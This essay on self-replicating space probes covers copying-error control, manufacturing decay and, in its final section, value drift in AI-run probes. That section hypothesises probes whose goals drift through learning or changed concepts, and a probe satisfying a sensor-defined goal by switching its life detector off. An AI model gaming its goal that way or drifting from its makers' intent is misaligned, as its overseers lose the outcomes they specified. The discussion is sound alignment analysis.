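REPRO's plan has about 9 × 10¹² bits. At an error rate of 10⁻⁹, each copy would contain about 9,000 errors, and perfect copies would practically never occur. At 10⁻¹⁵, about 99.1% of copies would be perfect, but errors would still accumulate over successive copies. After 37 copies, the probability that a line of probes still had the original plan would be about 72%. After 20,000, it would be about e⁻¹⁸⁰, so no probe at the far edge of the galaxy would have an intact plan. The target that Ellery and Eiben chose for a million lunar machines is far too loose for a galaxy if nothing else catches the errors.

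A check value such as Wiley's checksum can detect copying errors. After copying the instructions, the parent computes the value from the new copy and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the parent discards the copy and makes another, which takes little time compared with the centuries needed to build a probe.

With a well-designed check of n bits, a randomly damaged copy matches by accident about once in 2ⁿ cases. Suppose that 1% of 10¹¹ copies are corrupt, close to the share that an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would produce in REPRO's plan. The number of bad copies that pass a 32-bit check is then

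10⁹ / 2³² ≈ 0.2

in the whole history of the expansion. A 256-bit check would let through about 10⁻⁶⁸, or practically none. The extra 224 bits add nothing noticeable to a plan of nine trillion.

These figures assume that every parent carries out the check. If the checking circuit fails once in a million copyings and passes whatever it receives, about 1,000 corrupt copies get through, however long the check value is. Once the check value has a few dozen bits, adding a second, independent checking circuit helps more than adding more bits. Designers can also give critical instructions more protection, and Ellery suggests deeper coding for those such as the permitted number of offspring.

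### Eigen's error threshold

Evolutionary theory has its own limit on how long a copied text can be. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how many symbols a self-replicating molecule could have before copying errors destroyed the information in it. Suppose that the original sequence makes a copies of itself for every copy that a mutant makes, and that a fraction Q of the original's copies are perfect. The original keeps its place in the population only if its perfect copies outnumber what a mutant produces:

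aQ > 1

If each symbol has a small chance μ of miscopying and the sequence has L symbols, Q is about e^(−μL), and the condition becomes

L < ln(a) / μ

Above a certain length, the instructions pick up so many errors per copy that the population becomes a random mixture of sequences. The change at this limit is abrupt. For instance, if the original sequence copies itself 5% faster than the mutants, it survives only if copies contain fewer than about 0.05 errors on average.

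The threshold creates a paradox for the first living molecules. Without error-correcting machinery, a sequence could have only about 100 symbols, but a sequence that describes such machinery must be much longer. Probe designers avoid the paradox because they can give the first probe error-correcting codes. A plan as long as REPRO's with a 5% advantage over mutants needs an error rate below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The usual rate for space systems, 10⁻⁹, is far above this limit, and Ellery and Eiben's 10⁻¹⁵ is just below it.

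A fixed design requires much more than staying below the threshold. Below it, the original plan stays common, but any number of mutants can exist beside it. The original stays common only because it reproduces better than they do. If a mutation makes no difference to reproduction, as with many small changes to a probe's mission, then a equals 1, ln(a) is zero, and the original plan slowly disappears at any error rate above zero. Natural selection therefore does not protect a probe's goals, so only the codes and checks can preserve them.

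The opposite extreme, in which every mutation is fatal, is more useful to the makers. No mutants survive to outcompete the original, and errors only reduce the number of working offspring.

### Designs that break when they change

Freitas and Merkle call deliberately pursuing this extreme "design for nonevolvability". They point out that von Neumann made his machine able to build almost anything because he wanted its descendants to grow more complex. A designer who does not want this can replace the universal constructor with a machine that can build little besides itself.

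They also recommend a blueprint over a recipe. A blueprint lists parts and their positions, while a recipe lists steps. Von Neumann preferred the recipe, and biologists have explained that it suits evolution because mutations can have effects of any size. Changing an early step can transform the whole body, while changing a late step can make a fine adjustment. Changing one entry in a blueprint usually alters one part, which then probably fails to fit its neighbours.

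The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler argued that machines built from rigid parts are brittle in this way. He thought such a replicator need not be able to evolve, and that giving it that ability would be a separate and difficult project. In a related argument quoted by Freitas and Merkle, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that living things tolerate small changes to their designs because they descend from a long series of small changes that all worked. A human engineer, however, can jump straight to a precise design even if no similar design would work. Yudkowsky therefore wanted designers to check whether any likely single error in a replicator would produce another working machine.

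In 1989 Merkle added a rule against sex, meaning the exchange of instructions between replicators. Replicators that exchange instructions can combine changes that arose separately, and even bacteria evolve faster by swapping DNA. Under this rule, REPRO probes should never edit one another's caches, although Freitas had suggested they might.

Freitas and Merkle also report that larger, more redundant genomes seem to make replicators more evolvable. In an organism, a duplicated gene can change while the original keeps working, and may take on a new function. A voting system also relies on spare copies, but they have no chance to drift because each repair or copying removes any differences between them.

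The encryption that the nanotechnology safety guidelines recommend can make almost any design brittle. Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that evolution requires offspring that differ slightly from their parents and still work. If one flipped bit turns the entire plan into noise, a mutant differs greatly from its parent and doesn't work.

The parent must encrypt the plan before adding the error-correcting code, so that the offspring repairs what damage it can and then decrypts. The offspring almost always ends up with either the exact plan or nonsense. The protection ends at decryption, so an error in the working copy can still produce a faulty part, as it can in REPRO. If an error is too large for the code to repair, the makers lose a whole probe, even if the same error would only have shortened an antenna without encryption. This is worthwhile for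 makers who fear mutants more than they value any single probe.

### Replicators that copy but hardly evolve

Nobody has built a physical replicator to test these ideas on, but biologists have studied the evolvability of software replicators. In a system called Avida, short computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time. Researchers usually start Avida with a hand-written program, but LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated three billion random programs of 8, 15 or 30 instructions and found 170 that could start a colony. They then evolved ten populations from each of these for 1,000 generations.

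Most of the replicators more than doubled their fitness. LaBar and colleagues called the other 3% or so evolutionarily sterile, though a program could change and still count as sterile if its fitness less than doubled. They also described a more extreme case, a replicator for which every possible mutation is lethal. Ellery and Eiben cite this work when they suggest that engineers might design replicators whose mutations always cause failure. The experiment only partly supports this idea. It shows that some replicators can copy themselves but have little ability to evolve, but most random replicators evolve readily, so engineers would have to seek out the exceptions.

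One result supports Drexler's view of human designs. LaBar and colleagues also tested whether the standard hand-written ancestor, which has 15 instructions, could evolve new traits, in this case logic operations that the system rewards. All 58 random replicators of the same length evolved at least one trait in at least one population. The hand-written program did so in only one of its ten populations, the fewest of any program tested. Still, it did evolve, and nobody had designed it to resist change.

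A follow-up study, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015), distinguished the ability to evolve faster copying from the ability to evolve new traits. It kept every program at exactly 15 instructions and found 75 replicators among a billion random ones. Most belonged to one of two groups that copied themselves by different methods. The larger group, with 62 members, included the programs that became fastest at copying, but 36 of the 62 never evolved a new trait. The smaller group, with 12 members, improved its copying less, but seven of the 12 evolved new traits in every population. When the researchers selected for copying speed before rewarding new traits, the number of replicators in the larger group that evolved any trait fell from 26 to seven. The mutations that sped up copying had occupied places in the program where new traits might otherwise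 have arisen.

An audit of a probe design should check both whether a lineage could acquire new abilities and whether it could become better at copying itself. The second change could happen without the first, and it could lead to the runaway reproduction that worried Sagan and Newman.

The same study also found a kind of error that voting would not prevent. Only 22 of the 75 replicators copied themselves exactly. The other 53 made inexact copies even with random mutation switched off, because their copying routine put instructions in the wrong place. Such a routine makes the same mistake every time, so three runs would produce the same wrong result. A check value computed from the original would catch the mistake, as long as the parent does not recompute it from the faulty copy.

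### Impossible or only very slow

Wiley bases his confidence on the record of ordinary computers. Each bit in working memory is a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the computer must read and restore it many times a second. The world's computers do this with billions of bits each, and uncorrected errors are negligible. File copying and data transmission are similarly reliable. Wiley adds that a probe at least as intelligent as a person should notice when one of its offspring is badly abnormal. This safeguard is weaker in a fixed design, whose makers may have deliberately limited the probe's judgement.

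Ellery argues that codes can prevent mutation "to any arbitrary degree". He thinks machines have an advantage over cells because a cell must use energy to physically repair its DNA, while a computer only has to flip a bit back. In their earlier paper, Ellery and Eiben were less certain about what such codes achieve. The codes may halt evolution, suppress it while the capacity to evolve remains, or only slow it, so that errors still occur eventually if the population keeps growing past any limit on generations. Ellery and Eiben noticed that the argument is circular, because the limit on generations is itself stored information that the codes must keep intact. This circularity does not defeat the argument, because the limit keeps the number of copyings finite and the codes only have to protect the limit for that many copyings.

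Error-correcting codes can make the chance of mutation extremely small, but not zero, because for any finite code some pattern of damage turns one valid text into another. Some participants in online debates about immutable replicators claim that codes reduce the chance to exactly zero, since a text of N bits spread over a longer string of M bits can be recovered from any N of them. A good code can do this when it is clear which bits are missing, but flipped bits are harder to correct because their locations are unknown. The Reed–Solomon code for spacecraft, for example, can replace 32 missing symbols in a block of 255 but correct only 16 wrong ones.

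A probe's mutation rate need not rise just because it is above zero. Those who argue that it will tend to rise point out that some parts of a replicator can gain from change, much as a cancer cell prospers at the body's expense. Freitas and Merkle treat this concern as a design question, asking whether parts of a replicator can pass on information independently of the whole. The parts cannot do so in a probe whose plan is a single encrypted file. A rising mutation rate also requires a first mutant that can survive and pass on a higher rate. If the codes and checks make even one such mutant wildly improbable, selection has almost no chance to raise the rate.

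Yudkowsky makes a similar point with Price's equation, which in its simplest form reads

change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

If all the replicators are identical, the covariance is zero, and competition for resources changes nothing. He adds that complex adaptations need many rounds of selection. By his figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. One reader of the post objected that a disaster doesn't need a complex adaptation. If a separate circuit stops a replicator from reproducing, a single mutation that disables the circuit is enough. This is a good objection, so a design should be judged by the chance of one mutation among 10¹¹ copyings, not by the prospects for long-term evolution.

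Ellery and Eiben's third reading is correct if the error rate per copy is fixed and copying never stops, because a mutation will eventually occur. Wiley is right for every practical purpose if the makers know roughly how many copies they want, because they can choose codes and checks that make even one mutation extremely unlikely. Allowing for a million times as many copies would take only 20 more check bits. Both conclusions assume that faults are independent, that repairs happen on time and that the checking circuits work. They also apply only to the stored text, and a faulty constructor may build the same fault into its offspring even when every bit of the plan stays correct.

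## Errors that bypass the stored instructions

A probe's constructor, the machinery that builds its offspring, can read a perfect plan and still cut every part slightly too long if its cutting guide is worn. If one of those parts is the cutting guide for the next constructor, the offspring starts work with the fault built in, and a check of its memory will find nothing wrong. In von Neumann's scheme, offspring can inherit damage to the parent's constructor but not a broken antenna.

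### Ribosomes that make ribosomes

Living cells have the same problem. Ribosomes build proteins from copies of the plan in DNA, and because ribosomes themselves contain proteins, they also build the next ribosomes. A ribosome that makes mistakes will put some of them into its successors, which may then make more. The chemist Leslie Orgel described this danger in 1963 and later expressed it in an equation, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, write as

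eₜ₊₁ = E + αeₜ

Here eₜ is the error rate at one step, E is the baseline error rate, and α measures how strongly errors in the machinery cause errors in whatever it builds next. The error rate settles at E/(1 − α) if α is less than 1, and rises without limit if α is 1 or more. With a baseline of 0.1%, for example, the error rate settles at 0.2% if α is 0.5, but passes 6% in eight steps if α is 1.5.

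Cells normally stay on the stable side, but they still make many faulty proteins. According to *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, ribosomes make about one error in 10,000 steps, compared with one in 100 million for DNA copying. *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover* notes that single-celled organisms commonly copy their genomes perfectly but never build a perfect set of proteins. They cope partly by breaking down the faulty ones.

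Orgel thought that runaway errors might explain ageing, and biologists still disagree about this. According to the mouse study, the theory has been refuted, mainly by theoretical arguments and work on bacteria. But Zheng and colleagues found that among long-lived yeast strains, those with fewer errors tended to live longer. The equation is useful for probes whether or not errors explain ageing, because it allows for both stability and collapse.

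### Kowald's decaying probes

Axel Kowald, who studies ageing, applied the idea to spacecraft in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016). He points out that a probe's machines cut, weigh, solder and weld with limited accuracy, so the machines they build deviate from the plan and may work less accurately in turn. This can happen "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. People call both this process and Eigen's error threshold an "error catastrophe", but Eigen's threshold concerns copied text.

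Kowald thought too little was known about self-replicating machinery for a realistic model, so he used a deliberately simple one. A perfect probe has a functional state of 1, and after n generations the state is

S(n) = qⁿ

where q is the fraction of function that survives each copying. A probe in worse condition takes longer to build a copy:

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

The constant k sets the overall speed, and S_d is the state at which reproduction fails altogether. As S approaches S_d, the building time grows towards infinity.

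Kowald assumed that each copying loses 5% of function, that reproduction fails once function falls below 10%, and that the first copy takes 500 years to build. If stars are five light years apart and each flight takes 500 years, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They never reach 225 light years, because the 45th generation would fall below the 10% limit. Probes that copied themselves perfectly would get there in 45,000 years. The galaxy might therefore contain many civilisations, each surrounded by a small sphere of probes, with none close enough for its probes to have reached Ceres.

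How far the probes spread depends heavily on the assumed loss. If each copying lost 0.01% instead of 5%, reproduction would continue for about 23,000 generations, enough to cross the galaxy in steps of five light years. The model also keeps q below 1, so every lineage eventually fails, whereas Orgel's equation allows a stable outcome. Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe accurate enough to avoid this failure, so his conclusion depends on a separate argument that nobody would want to build one.

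### Why Kowald thinks nobody would build a stable probe

The argument assumes that makers have finite lifespans and finite resources. Kowald puts the upper limit on an intelligent being's life at a few thousand years, even for a species that has abolished ageing. Reaching a star 200 light years away would take 40,000 years with perfect probes, so he expects makers to care little about such distant results and to prefer earlier results from nearby stars.

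Accuracy affects how soon those results arrive. If it is very low, a probe can't build a working copy, or builds one slowly because its factory runs badly. If it is very high, the probe spends extra time rejecting parts and building inspection equipment. Building is fastest at an intermediate accuracy, which Kowald places below the level needed for stability. Makers might accept a somewhat slower probe so that the first few generations can still reproduce, but he thinks they would never accept the longer building time that permanent stability requires.

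The weak point in Kowald's argument is where he places the threshold. Makers with finite lives and budgets have a reason to save time, but it doesn't follow that a stable probe takes longer to build. A machine that must survive centuries in space and then build an entire factory may need such high accuracy that the first working design is already stable. Kowald drew the relation between accuracy and building time only as a qualitative curve and didn't estimate how much time stability would add.

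The assumption about motives also fits some makers better than others, since anyone who wants a fixed design already cares what probes will do long after their makers have died. Kowald argues that self-replication would be a small addition to machines developed for mining, requiring little more than extra blueprints. This makes short-lived lineages more likely, but it doesn't rule out a civilisation that wants a lasting one. His theory has the same difficulty as Sagan and Newman's in explaining the absence of probes, because a single exception would undermine it. It is more convincing as a warning that a lineage may decay if its makers do not devote resources to accurate copying.

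### Faults that copy themselves

In Kowald's model, faults make every probe worse until reproduction stops. A fault that leaves the probe working could last much longer. Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, compares such faults to prions. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins of the same kind refold into its shape, so it can multiply without any DNA or RNA of its own. His mechanical example is a lever arm that still works but has a defect that it causes in every arm it helps to make.

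An error that bypasses the stored instructions can be inherited even though the instructions stay constant, so natural selection can act on it. It lasts only if each copying preserves it almost exactly. If each copying preserved only 90% of a deviation, about 35% would remain after ten generations. A deviation that grew with each copying would eventually stop the machine from working.

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky argues that selection on these faults would probably be weak. He imagines a tiny device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a fault that saves one carbon atom and shortens the time to 999.99999 seconds. After 20,000 doublings, the ratio of faulty to normal devices would have risen by less than 0.02%.

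Kowald's argument suggests a fault with a much larger effect. If inspection slows building, a faulty gauge that accepts substandard parts will speed it up. If the probe then uses that gauge to calibrate its offspring's gauge, the faster-building line could spread for several generations before its poor workmanship began to hold it back.

A physical fault could also change how a lineage carries out its goals. Suppose a probe has orders to spare living worlds, but its life detector is not sensitive enough. If it calibrates its offspring's detector to match its own, its descendants will mine worlds that the makers wanted to protect. These descendants still satisfy both rules of a fixed design, because their core instructions are intact and they started with blank mutable state.

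Yudkowsky's proposed audit of likely errors can also cover physical faults. The designers would list the ways each part could plausibly come out wrong, then check whether a probe with each fault would still work and whether it would build the same fault into its offspring. If both are true, they could change the design so that the fault stops the machine, or have a different tool make the part.

The audit would be long. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an article on a personal website, roughly estimates that a probe might have 10,000 different components with 100 specifications each. That makes a million specifications to examine, before considering combinations of faults. An audit can also miss any fault its designers fail to imagine.

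### Checking the checker

Testing parts during construction is essential for a large machine. Freitas and Merkle suggest that the error rate may be the biggest limit on scaling up their design for a molecular assembler. If a probe had a million parts, each with a 0.1% chance of being defective, the chance that all of them worked would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But in 1997 Merkle showed that a machine can tolerate failure rates of 0.1% or more if it assembles small modules into larger ones and replaces every bad module before the next stage. The main overhead is then a small number of extra parts.

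Tests also make it harder for a fault to spread, because it is no longer enough for a faulty constructor to build another constructor with the same fault. Either the tests must be unable to measure the fault, or the constructor must also build a faulty tester that accepts it. The second case could easily arise if a probe used one inaccurate gauge both to make parts and to test them.

The testing equipment can itself go wrong. In an example from *The Error Correction Recursion Problem*, a parent's length sensor reads 1% high, and the parent calibrates its offspring's sensor to match. The offspring then makes parts of the wrong size, and its sensor measures them as correct. The article also describes a real failure that Sterpone and Violante studied in 2005, in reprogrammable chips that ran three copies of a circuit and took a majority vote. Up to 13% of radiation upsets could escape this protection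 because they altered the memory that defined the chip's circuits.

If a second checker checked the first, it would need a third to check it, and so on. Von Neumann showed in 1956 that such a series can end if the parts are reliable enough. In the simplest version of his argument, each level of voting turns an error rate of ε into cε², where c is a constant. If c is 100 and ε is 0.001, three levels reduce the error rate to 10⁻⁴, then 10⁻⁶, then 10⁻¹⁰. If ε starts at 0.02, the first two levels raise it to 0.04 and then 0.16. Extra checking helps only if the initial error rate is below a threshold, which is 1% in this example.

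The calculation is also valid only if the checkers fail independently. If a parent probe calibrates three gauges with the same 1% error, the gauges will agree and a majority vote will accept the wrong reading. Probes from different branches of a lineage could compare measurements, but they would share any fault older than their last common ancestor.

### Standards outside the probe

A probe can avoid inheriting its parent's calibration errors by measuring against something its parent did not make. Caesium atoms absorb and emit radiation at the same frequency in every star system, and the spacing between atoms in a pure crystal of a given material is the same under the same conditions. Engineers on Earth already use this approach, and since 2019 fixed physical constants have defined all seven SI base units. In 2021 Burt and colleagues reported that an atomic clock operating on its own in orbit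 drifted by only about three parts in 10¹⁶ per day.

The benefit grows with the number of generations. If every parent made its offspring's standard of length 0.01% too long, a probe's "metre" would be more than seven metres long after 20,000 generations. If the errors were equally likely in either direction, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 1.4%. A probe that measured its own standard against light from a known atom would have only its own 0.01% error, so α in Orgel's equation would be zero for this measurement.

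A probe can't use physical constants to check whether a bearing will last 500 years or whether a detector will recognise life. It could use standard test parts for some of these checks, but a part from home would wear out, and only one descendant could carry it. Storing a procedure for making the standard would be better. For instance, machinists can make accurately flat plates without a flat original by grinding three plates against one another in turn. The instructions could also specify chemical samples for testing a life detector.

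Before releasing an offspring, the parent could test each component, then each subsystem and finally the complete probe. The offspring could then build a working copy of itself, which Freitas and Merkle call the "fertility test". For a probe like REPRO, this would take another 1,000 years, and it still wouldn't detect a fault that ruins the tenth generation. Measurements against outside standards would still be necessary.

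Read-only memory keeps the test requirements fixed, including the wavelengths to measure against, the permitted tolerances and the results that should cause a rejection. An adaptable probe might respond to repeated failures by accepting worse parts, and its offspring might lower the standard again, but a probe with a fixed design can't rewrite those limits. Its offspring also starts with blank mutable state, so it must calibrate itself instead of copying its parent's calibration tables. As with copied text, a single faulty checking circuit could still let errors through, so makers should require tests that work in different ways, such as measuring a part with light and also running it under load.

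Ellery replied to Kowald in 2025 that error-correcting codes and a generation limit eliminate the error catastrophe, and that precision measurement and calibration can keep manufacturing accurate. The codes don't address Kowald's problem, which arises even when the stored instructions are perfect, though a generation limit would restrict how long the decline could continue. Measurement and calibration do address it, but Ellery's only source for the claim that they can keep manufacturing accurate is a history of precision engineering on Earth, where engineers could obtain new instruments from other workshops. He doesn't estimate how much extra time or equipment a probe would need, so that remains in dispute.

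Ellery also notes that a population of probes keeps expanding as long as it replicates faster than it fails. If each parent builds three offspring and one has an isolated defect, the other two can carry on, but the extra offspring don't help if all three inherit the same declining accuracy.

### Making every part

All these tests assume that a probe can build its own instruments and everything else it needs. Peter Marinko, who trained as a metallurgist and worked in industrial process engineering, argues in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) that building all this is the harder problem. He says discussions of probes usually dismiss the hardest stage in a phrase about mining local material and building a copy.

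Marinko thinks extracting rock is fairly easy but concentrating the useful elements is not. The methods used on Earth rely on gravity, water or air, which an asteroid lacks or has in a much less convenient form. Furnaces also need heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. Semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation may be especially difficult to make from local material. Marinko says a 1980 NASA study assumed that a system could make about 90 to 96% of its own components and import the rest, which engineers call "vitamins". He thinks the hardest parts to make are among these imports. Meanwhile, the probe is ageing, and engineers have almost no experience of machines that run for more than about 50 years.

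Marinko does not think physics forbids a self-replicating probe, but he asks whether one can obtain enough useful energy at each star to rebuild its whole manufacturing chain before damage overtakes it. If it can't, it hardly matters whether its instructions are intact. Even a probe that could make all its structural parts would have no reliable way to test its offspring if it couldn't make accurate sensors.

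In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) accepted some of the solutions that readers of the website Centauri Dreams had offered. He agreed that carbon for plastics is not scarce, since some asteroids contain 3 to 5% organic material, but a probe would still have to concentrate it. He also agreed that a magnetic field could hold and heat metal without a container. This would work for melting metallic iron, though the exposed metal would lose a lot of heat. Extracting iron from its oxide still requires a hot, enclosed space, and therefore a lining. One reader with industry experience thought engineers might solve the lining problem in a decade or two. He and Marinko both considered semiconductors much harder.

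Ellery and Eiben's lunar machine avoids semiconductors by using vacuum tubes, with silicone or ceramic insulation on the wires. It also comes closer than most proposals to the detailed production plan Marinko asked for. They list chemical reactions that turn lunar minerals and meteorite metal into steel, glass, magnets and silicone, and recover many of the chemicals for reuse. For example, hydrogen extracts iron from a lunar mineral and forms water, which the machine splits to get the hydrogen back. But the published plan still imports salt from Earth and gives no quantities for most of the materials or for the energy required. It shows that much of the chemistry could form a cycle, but not that a machine could build all its own parts.

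Another reader, Alex Tolley, suggested a factory ship that would travel from star to star and build probes that could not reproduce. The ship would carry the parts it couldn't make. Marinko liked the idea but pointed out that Tolley was accepting his main argument, because production must stop when the supply runs out. If each probe needed ten kilograms of these parts, 10¹¹ probes would need a billion tonnes.

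Another proposal was to start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as people did on Earth. Marinko agreed that this might work, but replied that humans had air, water, concentrated ores and the achievements of earlier societies to build on. He is now designing a virtual probe, Project Hephaistos, to list every part it must import and every problem he has set aside. Until someone completes such a list, his objection is a strong reason to doubt claims that these probes will soon be possible, but it is not evidence that no civilisation could build one.

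Some readers answered that life already reproduces itself from local materials. Marinko replied that organisms can do this because they tolerate many errors and lose most of their offspring, while selection preserves the ones that work. Engineers could design a probe to reproduce the same way, but he thinks they would have "lost the ability to say what it will become". That makes the approach unsuitable for makers who want the last copy to share the first one's goals.

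## Value drift without any mutation

Suppose that every safeguard against copying and manufacturing errors works. A probe built 20,000 generations after launch then has the same core instructions as the first one, bit for bit, and instruments that meet the original standards. Its makers might reason that because the instructions never change, the values never change either. This inference needs four premises:

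- Storage: the text in the probe's memory is the text that the makers wrote.
- Reference: the terms in the text still correspond to something in the probe's picture of the world.
- Reading: every probe applies those terms to new cases as the makers would have done.
- Control: the text, read in this way, decides what the probe does, and learned habits do not override it.

Read-only memory and error-correcting codes support only the storage premise. The rest can fail in a probe whose memory is perfect, because they concern how it uses the text. Let G be the goal that a probe in fact pursues, K its core instructions and S its mutable state. Then

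G = g(K, S)

where g is whatever process turns instructions and experience into aims. Holding K constant holds G constant only if g ignores S or S stays the same. In a fixed design, every new probe starts with the same S and therefore the same goal, but S can then change throughout the 5,000 years that a REPRO factory might run.

### Learning that reaches the goals

Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction does not protect against unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI system that pursues a goal in the real world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb, and these revisions might shift its values.

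Whether learning changes a probe's values depends on how its mind works. A designer might keep the goal in a separate module, such as a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. Learning would then change the probe's predictions about which action scores best, but not the formula. Human values, by contrast, appear to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and they change with hunger, age, social pressure, new information and new arguments. A probe with a mind like this might not get hungry or old, but it would still need new information, which could change its values.

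For example, suppose the instructions tell a probe to spare any world that is more likely than not to be alive. The probe starts with no evidence and puts the chance of life at one half. It then surveys 200 moons and asteroids and finds them all barren. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from past results, now puts the chance of life on the next body at 1 in 202. That body gives an ambiguous chemical reading, which is 20 times as likely to come from a living world as from a dead one.

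| | Odds of life before the reading | Odds after the reading | Chance of life | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% | Spare |
| Same probe after 200 barren bodies | 1 to 201 | about 1 to 10 | 9% | Mine |

The probe has reasoned correctly and its core instructions are intact, yet it now mines a moon that it would have spared on arrival. Only its beliefs have changed, since it would still spare the moon if better evidence showed life there. But a machine that works for centuries will probably save effort by turning experience into shortcuts. It might adopt the rule that readings like this moon's never indicate life, and stop running the slower tests. Its goal will have changed if the rule becomes so strong that the probe mines the moon even after seeing cells divide under a microscope.

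Finnveden and colleagues think drift of this kind might be exceptionally rare, but find it hard to be confident. They also note that if an AI system explicitly optimises for something very close to what its training rewards, there is little reason for training to make its goals unstable. This is a good argument for a separate goal module. But the module's description of the goal still depends on other concepts, which learning can change.

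### When the concepts change

An agent's ontology is the model it uses to represent the world, including what kinds of things exist. If the agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it can't plan until it has translated the goal into the new model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it is no longer obvious how the agent should score any state of the world.

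One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which it has whatever theory of the world it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's makers care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it. A probe whose goal was to keep its life detector from registering any damage could succeed by switching the detector off.

De Blanc instead translates the new model into the old one. Let φ(y | x) be the probability that state x of the new model corresponds to state y of the old one. The new score of x is then the average of the old scores:

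U_new(x) = Σ φ(y | x) U_old(y)

To find φ, the agent also needs a translation in the opposite direction. It can then predict an action's result either directly in one model or by translating into the other model, predicting there and translating back. The best pair of translations makes the two predictions, and the predicted sensor readings, agree as closely as possible.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five places. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third places. The right-hand end still scored 1 and everywhere else scored 0,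 as most people would expect.

The goal in this example is unusually easy to translate, because the agent can see the right-hand end whichever model it uses. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the same translation would give the five places scores of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. Standing in the middle would then count as about half a success, which the makers never considered.

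De Blanc presented the method as a starting point and described it as ad hoc and impractical for large models. That is a problem for a probe, whose model of chemistry would be far larger than a model of a corridor. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. Probes with a fixed design meet that condition fairly well, since they all build their instruments from the same plan.

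### A film on a warm moon

A hypothetical probe has the instruction "protect living things". On its makers' world, every living thing had all the properties in the table below and rocks had none, so nobody needed to decide which properties mattered. The probe then finds a mineral film on a warm moon.

| Property | Organisms at home | Rocks at home | The film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in energy to grow | Yes | No | Yes |
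| Copies its own pattern into new growth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolves by natural selection | Yes | No | No |
| Consists of cells | Yes | No | No |

The probe must protect the film if life means growth and copying, but may mine it if life means evolution or cells. Even complete knowledge of the film wouldn't settle which definition to use, because the makers' usage fits all of them equally well. An error-correcting code can't settle it either, because it can only restore the word "living", and the makers never chose a definition.

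A deeper change in the probe's science would make matters worse. Suppose it concludes that "living" is not a real category and replaces it with a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a structure owes to earlier copying. Organisms at home score above 0.9, rocks below 0.1 and the film 0.5. Under a translation like de Blanc's, the film might count as half alive. Further surveys could not raise this to 100% or lower it to zero, as they could with a 50% chance of life, so the probe must decide what a half-living thing deserves.

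The probe also has to classify itself. It takes in energy, grows a factory and copies its own description, so it is a living thing under some definitions. It might then conclude that it must protect other probes, including the runaway mutants that Sagan and Newman feared. The makers could add a sentence to exclude probes from the definition, but only if they thought of the problem before launch.

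### One text, many readers

Probes at different stars will meet different cases first, so they may interpret the unclear terms differently. If the core instructions contain ten such terms, each with two reasonable readings, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. If 10¹¹ probes chose among them at random, about 100 million would adopt each combination. Although all the probes would have identical instructions, any of them could accuse its neighbour of breaking the rules.

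Finnveden and colleagues expect that if separate systems each keep their own version of an institution's values, those versions will come to differ slightly, and they warn that the resulting conflict could do more harm than the original ambiguity. They suggest that an institution with a complex goal should interpret it centrally and have everyone else follow the rulings, since a central source can at least make a judgement call that everyone coordinates around. A single source is also a single point of failure, so they propose using several that settle their differences before anyone acts on the result.

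Communication delays limit this approach, as Finnveden and colleagues recognise. A REPRO probe could easily wait 20 years for a court ten light years away to rule on the film, but an answer from across the galaxy would take tens of thousands of years, which is too long to be practical. Each region would need its own court, and their rulings could diverge over time.

The makers could also send a stored mind, which would be better than a text because it could consider new cases and answer questions about them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the writers of the Bible, by contrast, recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about modern technology. The stored mind could be an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed many borderline cases with the makers. Every probe could carry the same mind in read-only memory and start a fresh copy whenever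 it met an unclear case.

This would solve much of the reading problem, because the judge holds far more detail than a list of rules. But a newly started judge has no information about the moon or the film, so someone must brief it, and a complicated situation can be summarised in many ways. Two identical judges may reach different verdicts because one is first shown a time-lapse recording of the film spreading and the other is first shown its chemical formula.

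### Telling drift from learning

If a judge changes its mind after learning something, the makers would want to know whether it has drifted or has only applied the old goal to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues say the answer depends on the goal, but they give three grounds for suspecting drift:

1. The original version stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the better-informed version now wants something contrary to them.
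2. A less-informed version, after hearing a short but faithful summary of what the better-informed version wants or how it reasons, is confident that it has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken.
3. The verdict depends on something that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

A clear contradiction of the instructions is the easiest case to recognise. If they forbid mining any world with cells and the probe mines one, it has broken them under any interpretation. The film is a harder case because the instructions don't mention films.

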